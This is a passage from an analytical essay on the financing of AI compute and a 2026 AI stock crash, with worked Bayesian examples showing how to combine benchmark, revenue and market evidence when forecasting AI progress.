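The companies differ widely from this average. Oracle, for example, has much less cash coming in than Microsoft. The average also leaves out data centers that other companies build with borrowed money and rent to the hyperscalers. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including such commitments, is just over $4 trillion. Most of the bonds the hyperscalers sold in 2025 don't come due for more than five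 years, so a crash wouldn't raise the cost of that debt for some time.

The companies most at risk are the neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. They had trouble raising money even before November because US interest rates rose in late summer, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Neoclouds and data center developers with low credit ratings borrowed $37 billion through bonds in 2026, more than four times as much as in 2025. That is only about 5 percent of the five hyperscalers' capex, so the borrowers in the worst trouble finance a small part of total spending.

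The damage could spread through their lenders and suppliers, though. Private funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and other information technology companies in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. Some have already had to sell assets because investors wanted their money back. BIS also points to the contractors that design and build data centers, whose finances are comparatively weak. They would lose work if the hyperscalers slowed construction, even if the hyperscalers were in no danger.

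### Circular deals

Some of the money for AI chip and computing orders comes from the companies that sell the chips and computing. In a circular deal, a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer or neocloud, which commits to buying chips or computing from that investor for several years.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. At Nvidia's margin of about 75 percent, the chips cost only $2.5 billion to make, so the chip maker gets its stake cheaply as long as it has chips to spare. If the chip maker's share price then falls and it stops investing, the developer can't afford the next order. The chip maker's sales fall, and its share price falls further.

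BIS considers circular deals the most prominent of several opaque arrangements. Another is data centers that outside firms build and lease to hyperscalers, often under contracts that let the hyperscaler leave early. BIS concludes that together these arrangements account for "a sizeable share" of the sector's financing and expected revenue. Their terms are rarely public, and two lenders may be relying on the same chips as collateral without knowing it.

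*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions and so commit more money than the whole sector can earn back. If revenue disappoints, the boom turns into a bust, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. Borrowing and circular deals make a bust more likely because they let companies commit earlier. BIS used the model to examine a case where AI is half as productive as companies hope and some of the deals unravel, and found that the sector as a whole could lose money.

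The result depends on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market. If customers keep using AI from several developers, as they have so far, companies have less reason to race. But managers who believe in a winner-take-most market will behave as the model predicts even if they are wrong.

### Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published in August before the sell-off, uses Anthropic to test whether a lack of money will stop AI developers from getting more computing power. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced a $50 billion plan to build computing infrastructure. Using public disclosures, Epoch AI found $49.7 billion in loans behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply.

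About $34.5 billion of that pays for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which will need just over 1 gigawatt of power in total. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo put the money into a separate company, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from TPU sales, promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying.

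The separate company sold its debt in three parts:

| Part | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The interest rates on A2 and B differ by 2.75 percentage points, so Broadcom's promise of support is worth up to $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound because lenders to B are also repaid last.

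The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The computing company Fluidstack will rent them to supply Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even with Google's support, lenders to one site, Lake Mariner, charged 7.75 percent interest. Epoch AI's author attributes that rate to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

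Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on developers' computing power. Lenders put up almost $50 billion for Anthropic, a company with a short track record, and its revenue has since grown several times over. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. At the first deal's price, the equipment alone could cost nearly $700 billion, almost as much as the five hyperscalers' total capital spending in 2026.

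The arrangement is vulnerable to a crash. Broadcom and Google make it cheaper because lenders trust them more than they trust Anthropic, but both companies depend on the AI boom. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to miss its payments, Broadcom would probably be losing chip sales at the same time. By late November, the cost of insuring the debt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reached a record high. Lenders might still trust Alphabet, but the next deal would cost more.

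The study also counts only deals that went through. A panel that The Information, a technology news site, held with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda reached the opposite conclusion, that capital rather than chips is the main bottleneck. These companies have an interest in attracting lenders, but they also have experience borrowing without Google's support. Money is probably plentiful only for projects with a strong backer, and a crash would widen the gap between them and the rest.

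### When less money becomes less computing power

Cancelled orders take time to affect AI developers, because developers are still receiving equipment that investors financed earlier. Anthropic's TPUs arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and lenders should have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. A crash in late 2026 would therefore have little effect on the computing power available for the next year's models. The main effect would come in 2028 and later, when the data centers that companies never started building would have opened.

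AI progress can slow even if spending stays flat. Suppose a developer's computing power grew 2.5-fold in the past year, from 40 units to 100. If it buys another 60 units next year, it will have 160, which is only 1.6-fold growth. A forecaster who hears that capex has "held up" after a crash should check whether it is still growing.

### How much a compute slowdown matters

A crash's effect on capability depends on how fast effective compute still grows. For example, if training compute grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms make it 3 times as productive each year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. If a crash cuts growth in training compute to 2-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year.

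That sounds like a fall of 60 percent, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. If 15-fold growth adds 15 points a year, then growth by a factor of G adds

points per year = 15 × log(G) / log(15)

For G = 6, log(6)/log(15) is 0.66, so progress continues at 66 percent of its former pace, or about 10 points a year. The table gives other cases. Its last column uses the rule of thumb that a 5-point gain doubles the time horizon.

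| Growth in computing power | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Index points a year | Growth in time horizon a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 15 | 8 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 12.2 | 5.4 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 9.9 | 4 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 7.7 | 2.9 times |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 6.1 | 2.3 times |

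Even if computing power stopped growing, better algorithms would keep progress at about 40 percent of its old pace. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed split between computing power and algorithms. If algorithms contributed less than a factor of 3, a crash would slow progress more.

### Why algorithms might slow too

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power. A developer short of money may shift chips from research to paying customers and hire fewer people. Coding agents that speed up research run on the same chips. In the fourth row of the table, the gain from algorithms also falls to 2 times, and progress slows to about half its old pace.

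A crash could also reduce developers' revenue, which pays for much of their research. Start-ups that depend on investors' money would probably cut their spending on AI first. Other customers would follow if the crash caused a recession. BIS thinks a crash is more likely to do that than it used to be, because American households now own more shares and would spend less after prices fell.

On the other hand, a shortage of money would give developers more reason to do research that makes models cheaper to train and run.

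### What would soften the effect

Chips keep working after their owner goes bankrupt. If CoreWeave failed, its creditors would want to keep its data centers full, and they could charge less than CoreWeave because they wouldn't have to recover the original cost. AI developers with cash would benefit from the lower prices.

New chips would probably also get cheaper. Nvidia could halve its prices and still keep half of the revenue from each sale as margin. In the earlier example, if prices fell by a quarter, a developer that spent the same money would get 80 units, for a total of 180 and growth of 1.8 times.

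The leading developers could also take computing power from other users. Epoch AI estimates that they use only a minority of the world's AI computing. A developer with 10 percent of the total could double its computing power by raising its share to 20 percent, even if nobody built another data center. This could soften the first years of a slump, though the developer would have to outbid other users.

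### Causes that slow progress and lower prices together

A crash and a slowdown can also share a cause, such as local opposition to data centers. In *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater*, Kollmann (2026) reports figures from the bank Citi showing that US bans and pauses on data centers rose from close to zero in mid-2025 to about 20 by December and more than 500 by October 2026. finanzen.at's *The AI Selloff Is Getting Worse* adds that the next governor of Texas, one of the biggest data center markets, campaigned on pausing new construction.

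The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the data center capacity due to open in the US in 2028 at risk, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. If US capacity would otherwise have doubled that year, losing all of that 30 percent would mean it grew to only 1.7 times its starting level. Companies could avoid some of the loss by building elsewhere. The remaining loss would slow AI progress even if share prices recovered completely, because companies would still lack places to build.

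Safety concerns can have a similar effect. In 2026 some AI developers paused training or shelved models they had planned to release. A pause delays the next model immediately, whereas a ban on data centers takes years to have its full effect. When a developer shelves a model, the capability exists, but customers can't pay for it and outsiders can't test it, so revenue and public benchmarks both understate what AI can do.

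Investors treat companies differently when they expect less building. On September 14, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3 percent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating companies that need AI capex to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it. They made the same bet after the November elections but reversed it within a day.

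Hyperscalers can pay for new data centers after a crash, but their managers may decide not to build them if shareholders reward lower spending. That could slow AI progress.

### How far a crash would delay AI milestones

Because of the lag in computing power, a crash would barely affect the nearest milestones. The table shows how long it would take to reach a milestone if the slump lasts two years and if it never ends. In both scenarios, the index keeps rising by 15 points a year for the first year after the crash, then slows to 10 points a year.

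| Distance to the milestone | Without a crash | Two-year slump | Permanent slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 30 points | 2 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 points | 4 years | 4.7 years | 5.5 years |

A forecaster who expects a milestone in 2028 should therefore delay that forecast by months for a crash like this one, and one who expects it in the 2030s might delay it by a year or more. Capability also kept improving through financial trouble in the outcomes that Wildeford and Cahn thought most likely.

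Many people would probably take a crash as proof that AI had failed, because share prices are in the news every day and a 40 percent fall is easier to understand than a few points on a capability index. But in the third row of the earlier table, where a crash cuts the growth of computing power from 5 times to 2 times, time horizons still quadruple every year. Governments that stopped preparing for more capable AI because of the crash would be misjudging what was coming. Investors could make the same mistake and refuse to fund developers whose models were still improving, which would slow progress.

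The pessimists would sometimes be right, because disappointing models can set off a crash. The order of events helps show whether that happened. If scores flatten while computing power is still growing quickly and investors then sell, slowing technical progress probably caused the crash. If scores flatten a year or two after the crash, when the missing data centers would have opened, a shortage of computing power more likely caused the flattening.

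## Combining capability and market evidence in one forecast

The order of events can show whether a crash followed a slowdown in AI progress or caused it, but only a year or two later. To learn something from a crash on the day it happens, a forecaster has to have written down beforehand how likely one was with a slowdown and without one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write separate questions about capability, revenue and price, each with a date and a rule for settling it.
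2. Forecast capability.
3. Forecast revenue and price for each capability outcome.
4. Update the forecasts together when new evidence arrives.
5. Allow for the effect of prices on later progress.

The forecast starts with capability because, over a year or so, capability affects revenue and prices more than they affect capability. Prices affect later progress mostly through data centers, which take more than a year to build.

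### Questions with a date and a rule

The chance that "the AI bubble bursts" depends on what counts as bursting. The Nasdaq peaked on October 6, 2026. Four days later, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a burst by the end of the year at 6 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?* reports that Nvidia had lost nearly half its value by November 20.

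The traders could still be right about the question they were betting on. Under the rule in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, at least three events from a list have to happen within a 90-day period. The list includes Nvidia closing 50 percent below its record, a fund of chip shares closing 40 percent below its own, a bankruptcy at OpenAI or Anthropic, and a fall in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip to $1. A crash in share prices might not be enough to meet the rule, so the 6 percent doesn't measure the chance of a crash.

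Manifold, where people bet play money, has two similar questions with very different rules. *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* resolves yes if a fund that holds the "Magnificent Seven" (the largest US technology companies) falls 35 percent within 10 trading days. *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* requires at least three major news outlets to describe a burst or crash, as well as a sustained downturn, such as three leading AI companies' shares staying 30 percent below their peaks for three months. In spring 2026, traders gave the first event a 41 percent chance by the end of 2027 and the second 39 percent. But the first is far more extreme, since even the autumn sell-off took more than six weeks to lower the Nasdaq by a fifth. The traders probably bet on the titles and ignored the rules.

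Some questions have no workable resolution rule. In *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about a 30 percent fall in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." Anthropic had no publicly traded shares then, and RAND warned that the answer might not be clear for 6 to 12 months afterwards.

A forecasting question can also define a crash by revenue instead of share prices. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus, one criterion is a quarter in which Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion. Remmelt thought he had about a 25 percent chance of winning, and Marcus thought Remmelt's chance was about 4 percent. Nvidia's results on November 17 beat analysts' forecasts, so the fall that nearly halved its share price didn't help Remmelt.

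A question about a company's valuation can go wrong if it's unclear which shares to count. In early November, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66 percent chance to a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and about 6 percent to the range just below. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion counting stock options and restricted stock, and about $1.3 trillion without them.

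A usable set of questions, written in early October 2026, might look like this:

| Subject | Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a slowdown | Will the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by less than 10 points in the year to September 30, 2027? | Both scores from the same edition of Epoch AI's table |
| Revenue: a shortfall | Will OpenAI and Anthropic together book less than three times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2027 as a year earlier? | Company accounts, with the same accounting method for both quarters |
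| Price: a crash | Will the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index close at least 40 percent below its highest close of the previous two years by September 30, 2028? | Daily closing prices |

The revenue threshold matches the capability threshold. At the slower growth rates that the AI Futures Project uses, 10 index points correspond to revenue growth of 3 to 3.6 times.

### Capability first, then revenue and price

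The probabilities in this example are invented. In early October 2026, a forecaster considers the index's steady rise and the growing cost of training, and gives a slowdown a 35 percent chance.

Next, the forecaster estimates the probability of a revenue shortfall for each capability outcome. A slowdown makes a shortfall likely but not certain, because customers can keep adopting existing models. The forecaster's estimates are 70 percent with a slowdown and 25 percent without one. The price question then has four cases, one for each combination of capability and revenue outcomes.

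| Capability | Revenue | Chance of this combination | Chance of a crash if it happens | Contribution to the overall chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Shortfall | 0.35 × 0.70 = 24.5% | 90% | 22.05% |
| Slowdown | No shortfall | 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% | 40% | 4.2% |
| No slowdown | Shortfall | 0.65 × 0.25 = 16.25% | 80% | 13% |
| No slowdown | No shortfall | 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75% | 20% | 9.75% |

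The last column adds up to a 49 percent chance of a crash. If there is a slowdown, the chance is (22.05 + 4.2)/35, or 75 percent. If there isn't, it is (13 + 9.75)/65, or 35 percent.

About half of the industries whose shares had doubled and beaten the market by a wide margin crashed within two years, so a total of 49 percent is plausible for a booming industry. A total of 20 or 80 percent would be a reason to revise the guesses.

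### Updating on a crash and on test results

Now suppose the crash comes. The forecaster updates with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't):

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with a slowdown / chance of the evidence without one)

The old odds of a slowdown are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. A crash is 2.14 times as likely with a slowdown as without one (0.75/0.35). Multiplying the two gives new odds of 1.15, or a probability of 54 percent (1.15/2.15). If two years had passed without a crash, the same method would have lowered the probability of a slowdown to 17 percent.

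Suppose new models then keep the benchmark index on its old pace through spring 2027. The forecaster thinks this had a 75 percent chance of happening without a slowdown and a 25 percent chance with one, because progress could still falter over the summer. Since the results are three times likelier without a slowdown, the forecaster divides the odds of a slowdown by three, to 0.38, which is a 28 percent chance. That is below the 35 percent the forecaster started with, despite the crash.

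The answer depends on the inputs, and the table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of a crash | Chance of a slowdown after a crash | Chance of a slowdown after a crash and good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 54% | 28% |
| Starting chance of a slowdown is 20%, not 35% | 43% | 35% | 15% |
| Starting chance of a slowdown is 50% | 55% | 68% | 42% |
| Chance of a crash without a slowdown is 15%, not 35% | 36% | 73% | 47% |
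| Chance of a crash without a slowdown is 60% | 65% | 40% | 18% |
| Good results are 1.5 times likelier without a slowdown, not 3 | 49% | 54% | 43% |
| Good results are 10 times likelier without a slowdown | 49% | 54% | 10% |

People who treat a crash as proof that AI has failed in effect assume that shares rarely crash for any other reason. Three of the four usual bubble claims describe a crash without a slowdown in AI progress, so a 60 percent chance of a crash without a slowdown is easier to defend than a 15 percent chance. At 60 percent, a crash raises the probability of a slowdown by only five percentage points.

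The details of a crash are also evidence. The chip index crashed in autumn 2026 and by December 1 had fallen 45 percent, apparently from its peak, according to the column *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that chip makers' shares went from nearly 35 times the coming year's expected earnings to 10 times in just over a year. Investors were paying much less for each dollar of expected profit, which fits doubts about the more distant future.

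Those doubts seem to have been mainly about customers. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo pointed out that analysts expected the technology companies selling AI to double their operating cash flow between 2025 and 2028, while analysts of the companies buying it expected much more modest gains. Both forecasts couldn't be right, and investors who doubted the one for the sellers could sell their shares without changing their minds about what AI models can do. A forecaster should therefore treat this crash as only slightly more likely with a slowdown in AI progress than without one.

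### Allowing for the effect on later progress

Besides serving as evidence, the crash can slow progress from 2028 onward by making funding scarcer, so the forecaster needs another capability question about 2028.

This example keeps the invented numbers, including the 28 percent chance of a slowdown in the year to September 2027. If funding had stayed normal, the forecaster would give slow progress in 2028 a 60 percent chance after that slowdown and a 25 percent chance otherwise. The overall chance would then be 0.28 × 0.60 + 0.72 × 0.25, or about 35 percent. If scarcer funding raises the two chances to 75 and 40 percent, the overall chance rises to about 50 percent.

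The crash therefore makes slow progress in 2028 more likely, even though the good test results have made a slowdown before then less likely. Making a separate forecast for each date keeps the two effects apart. A forecaster who asked only whether "AI progress will slow" would have to combine them, and probably couldn't tell afterwards which estimate had been wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

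The updating example treated the crash and the benchmark results as separate evidence, but they are partly connected because investors watch benchmarks. Part of the 75 percent chance of a crash given a slowdown came from cases in which poor scores would make investors sell. Those cases are less likely once the scores are good. If that lowers the chance from 75 to 50 percent, and the chance of a crash without a slowdown stays at 35 percent, the final probability of a slowdown is 20 percent, not 28.

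The error is larger with revenue. Suppose the forecaster learns that revenue fell short, which has a 70 percent chance with a slowdown and a 25 percent chance without one, a ratio of 2.8. The chance of a slowdown rises from 35 to 60 percent. Then shares crash, and the forecaster multiplies the odds by the same 2.14 as before and arrives at 76 percent. But investors sold largely because of the revenue shortfall. Given a shortfall, the chance of a crash is 90 percent with a slowdown and 80 percent without one, so the correct ratio is 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, and the chance of a slowdown should be 63 percent.

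In the same table, healthy revenue alone lowers the chance of a slowdown to 18 percent, and a crash then raises it to 30 percent.

Forecasters also use revenue directly, as the AI Futures Project does to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Someone who combines that estimate with the rise in Anthropic's share price has probably counted Anthropic's sales twice. The valuations of different AI companies are not independent evidence either. Martin cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms.

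Prediction market odds often reflect information already in share prices. Traders on the betting site Kalshi cut the chance that the S&P 500 would pass 8,000 in 2026 from 72 percent on October 13 to 6 percent on November 20, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). The index had moved away from 8,000, and six weeks remained in the year. A forecaster who has already accounted for the fall in share prices learns almost nothing more from the odds.

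To avoid counting the same information twice, a forecaster can take the evidence one piece at a time and estimate how much more likely each new piece is with a slowdown than without one, given everything already counted. If the forecaster does this properly, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the forecast.

### Three methods that share one model

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. They are based on METR's time horizons, the leading developer's revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. He was struck that the methods "independently" gave him basically the same answer, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

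The uplift method is the simplest to follow. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI currently makes these engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If the current uplift is only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, reaching a gain of 19 takes almost nine doublings, or 44 months.

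The three methods are only partly independent. Each determines how capable a system must be to count as an Automated Coder, but the same model then turns that level into a date, using the same assumptions about computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three methods. He says he did so without working out the results first, which makes deliberate matching unlikely, but the project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

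Statistics gives a way to estimate what the agreement is worth. If n methods are equally uncertain and a share ρ of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent methods. With three methods and 70 percent of the variance in common, that is 3/2.4, or 1.25. If each date has a standard deviation of two years, three independent methods would reduce it to 1.2 years, but these three reduce it only to 1.8. The 70 percent is a guess, but a shared model makes a high figure likely.

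The project's own way of combining the methods is more cautious than Kokotajlo's remark. Each forecaster gives every method a weight, and the model takes a weighted mixture:

chance by a given date = w₁ × (chance under method 1) + w₂ × (chance under method 2) + w₃ × (chance under method 3)

The weights add up to 1. If the methods give chances of 60, 40 and 30 percent, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture gives 48 percent. If all three methods give 60 percent, the mixture also gives 60 percent, so the errors they share can't create false confidence. The project gives coding uplift the most weight, partly because its growth looks closest to exponential, although time horizons are easier to measure.

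The forecasters then adjusted the result by hand. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident because the methods agreed. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, partly to allow for mistakes nobody has thought of. Halstead's adjustment is easier to justify because methods that agree can still share a mistake.

Forecasters can use a mixture, or weighted average, to combine several methods that answer the same question from overlapping data, and Bayes' rule to update on new evidence. Someone who has already used a crash to update the chance of a slowdown shouldn't also average in a market-based estimate, because that would count the same fall in prices twice.

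### How forecasters have done

In late 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
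| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. The low revenue forecasts are surprising because the group was unusually optimistic about the technology. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this were no better at predicting benchmarks than the others.

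Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast also implied growth of 3.4 times, while actual growth from the correct figure was about 4.8 times. The low starting figure and the low growth estimate each reduced the forecast by a factor of about 1.4.

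Nine forecasters on Metaculus also underestimated this figure. In March 2025, their median on *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $17.5 billion, with a 25 percent chance of more than $28.3 billion. The result was just above $28.3 billion, so their range was more useful than their median.

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra reviewed her own survey entry on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, which was too low. For December 2026 she forecast an index score of 169, up from 154, and median combined annualized revenue of $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August 2026, so her median will probably be too low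 again, though the actual figure should fall within her range.

Panels of experts have also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 33 percent at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, so that score is five correct answers, but the experts had expected it to take about five years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that by spring 2026 panelists had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

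The median expert in the same project expected the valuation per employee of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would be $13 million or less, a fall of about 8 percent. The forecast from an earlier round, summarized by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), was that global private investment in AI would double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, only about 12 percent growth a year.

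Forecasts of share prices have a shorter record, and the easy questions dominate it. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 percent chance on Metaculus' *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before March 28, 2025?* (2025), and it didn't. In June 2026, Metaculus showed these live forecasts:

- a 25 percent chance of a crash in the Magnificent Seven's shares before 2027
- a 7.2 percent chance that Nvidia would close below $100 in 2026
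- a 41.5 percent chance that the US stock market would fall more than 10 percent in some week before 2027.

The last figure looks far too high, because the market has had only a few weekly falls that large in the past 40 years.

Other open questions have too few forecasters to be very informative. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025), which covers 2027, stood at 82.5 percent in June 2026 with only two forecasters. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, so the forecast looks reasonable, but the two forecasters couldn't have known that figure in June.

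Polymarket traders correctly predicted the direction of Nvidia's shares nearly 79 percent of the time across hundreds of markets, but then missed the fall in October 2026 (Thoelcke, 2026, *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*). Traders can build a record like that by betting that a rising share will keep rising, but this strategy fails when the trend reverses.

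### How far to defer to markets

Some economists think forecasters should give market prices a good deal of weight, because prices combine what many people know and anybody who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. Chow and colleagues give two examples of markets working out facts that were not yet public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information came out. After hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, shares in producers of lithium, the material used in the bombs, rose 461 percent, while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat.

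Both examples concern facts that some people already knew. Nobody yet knows when AI will be able to automate most work, so there may be no hidden answer for prices to reflect. The incentives are also weaker for distant events, because a fund's clients may withdraw their money before its bet pays off. The insurance motive distorts the information in AI share prices too.

Extinction is the hardest risk to price. Nobody can profit from shares by correctly predicting it, so high share prices for chip makers reflect only the futures in which shareholders survive. Bond yields should still respond to the risk, as Chow and colleagues argue, although the researchers accept that prices might never correct if a catastrophe happened overnight.

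They call their argument from bond yields "only one model among a mixture of models", which seems right. How much weight it deserves depends on the question. For share prices over the next year, a forecaster should start from the current price, because few people beat it consistently. For capability over the next year, test results are more direct evidence and arrive sooner. Bond yields help most with claims that AI will almost certainly transform the economy within 20 years, because such claims imply yields far above current ones.

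Prediction markets and forecasting sites deserve less weight than the stock market. Chow and colleagues point out that sites without real money, such as Metaculus and Manifold, lack the pressure to correct mistakes. Polymarket uses real money, but traders there had staked only about $319,000 on Anthropic's IPO valuation, while the offering raised $81.3 billion.

Newspapers are an even weaker guide. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* describes a study of 795,964 articles in The Economist over 170 years. On average, the articles implied a 20 percent chance of a major market collapse within six months, but the actual frequency was about 5.7 percent. Unusually intense warnings tended to come before lower returns, especially for the Nasdaq. A forecaster can therefore ignore the usual level of alarm but should take some notice when it rises well above that.

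### Common mistakes

Most of these mistakes leave a trace in the forecaster's own numbers, so it helps to write them down.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Confusing the chance of a crash given a slowdown with the chance of a slowdown given a crash | The forecaster uses 75% where the example gives 54% |
| Counting a cause and its effect as separate evidence | The forecast jumps when shares react to results the forecaster already knew |
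| Guessing each probability separately | The overall chance of a crash lies outside the range between the chances with and without a slowdown |
| Changing the conditional chances after the event to explain it away | No crash or test result ever moves the forecast |
| Starting from old data | The forecast for next year is close to today's value, or already below it |
| Giving ranges that are too narrow | Well over half of the results fall outside the ranges that should contain half of them |
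| Treating agreement between related methods as proof | The combined range is much narrower than any single method's, though the methods share inputs |
| Applying a funding squeeze too early | The forecast for next year's models drops, although developers have already paid for the chips |
| Using a vague question | Two people look at the same prices and disagree about the answer |

A forecaster's chances of a slowdown with and without a crash, weighted by how likely each outcome is, should average to the starting figure. In the example, the chance of a slowdown becomes 54 percent if a crash comes and 17 percent if it doesn't. Those outcomes have chances of 49 and 51 percent, so the average is 35 percent, the same as at the start. If a forecaster would become more worried about a slowdown after a crash but no less worried without one, the starting figure is too low.
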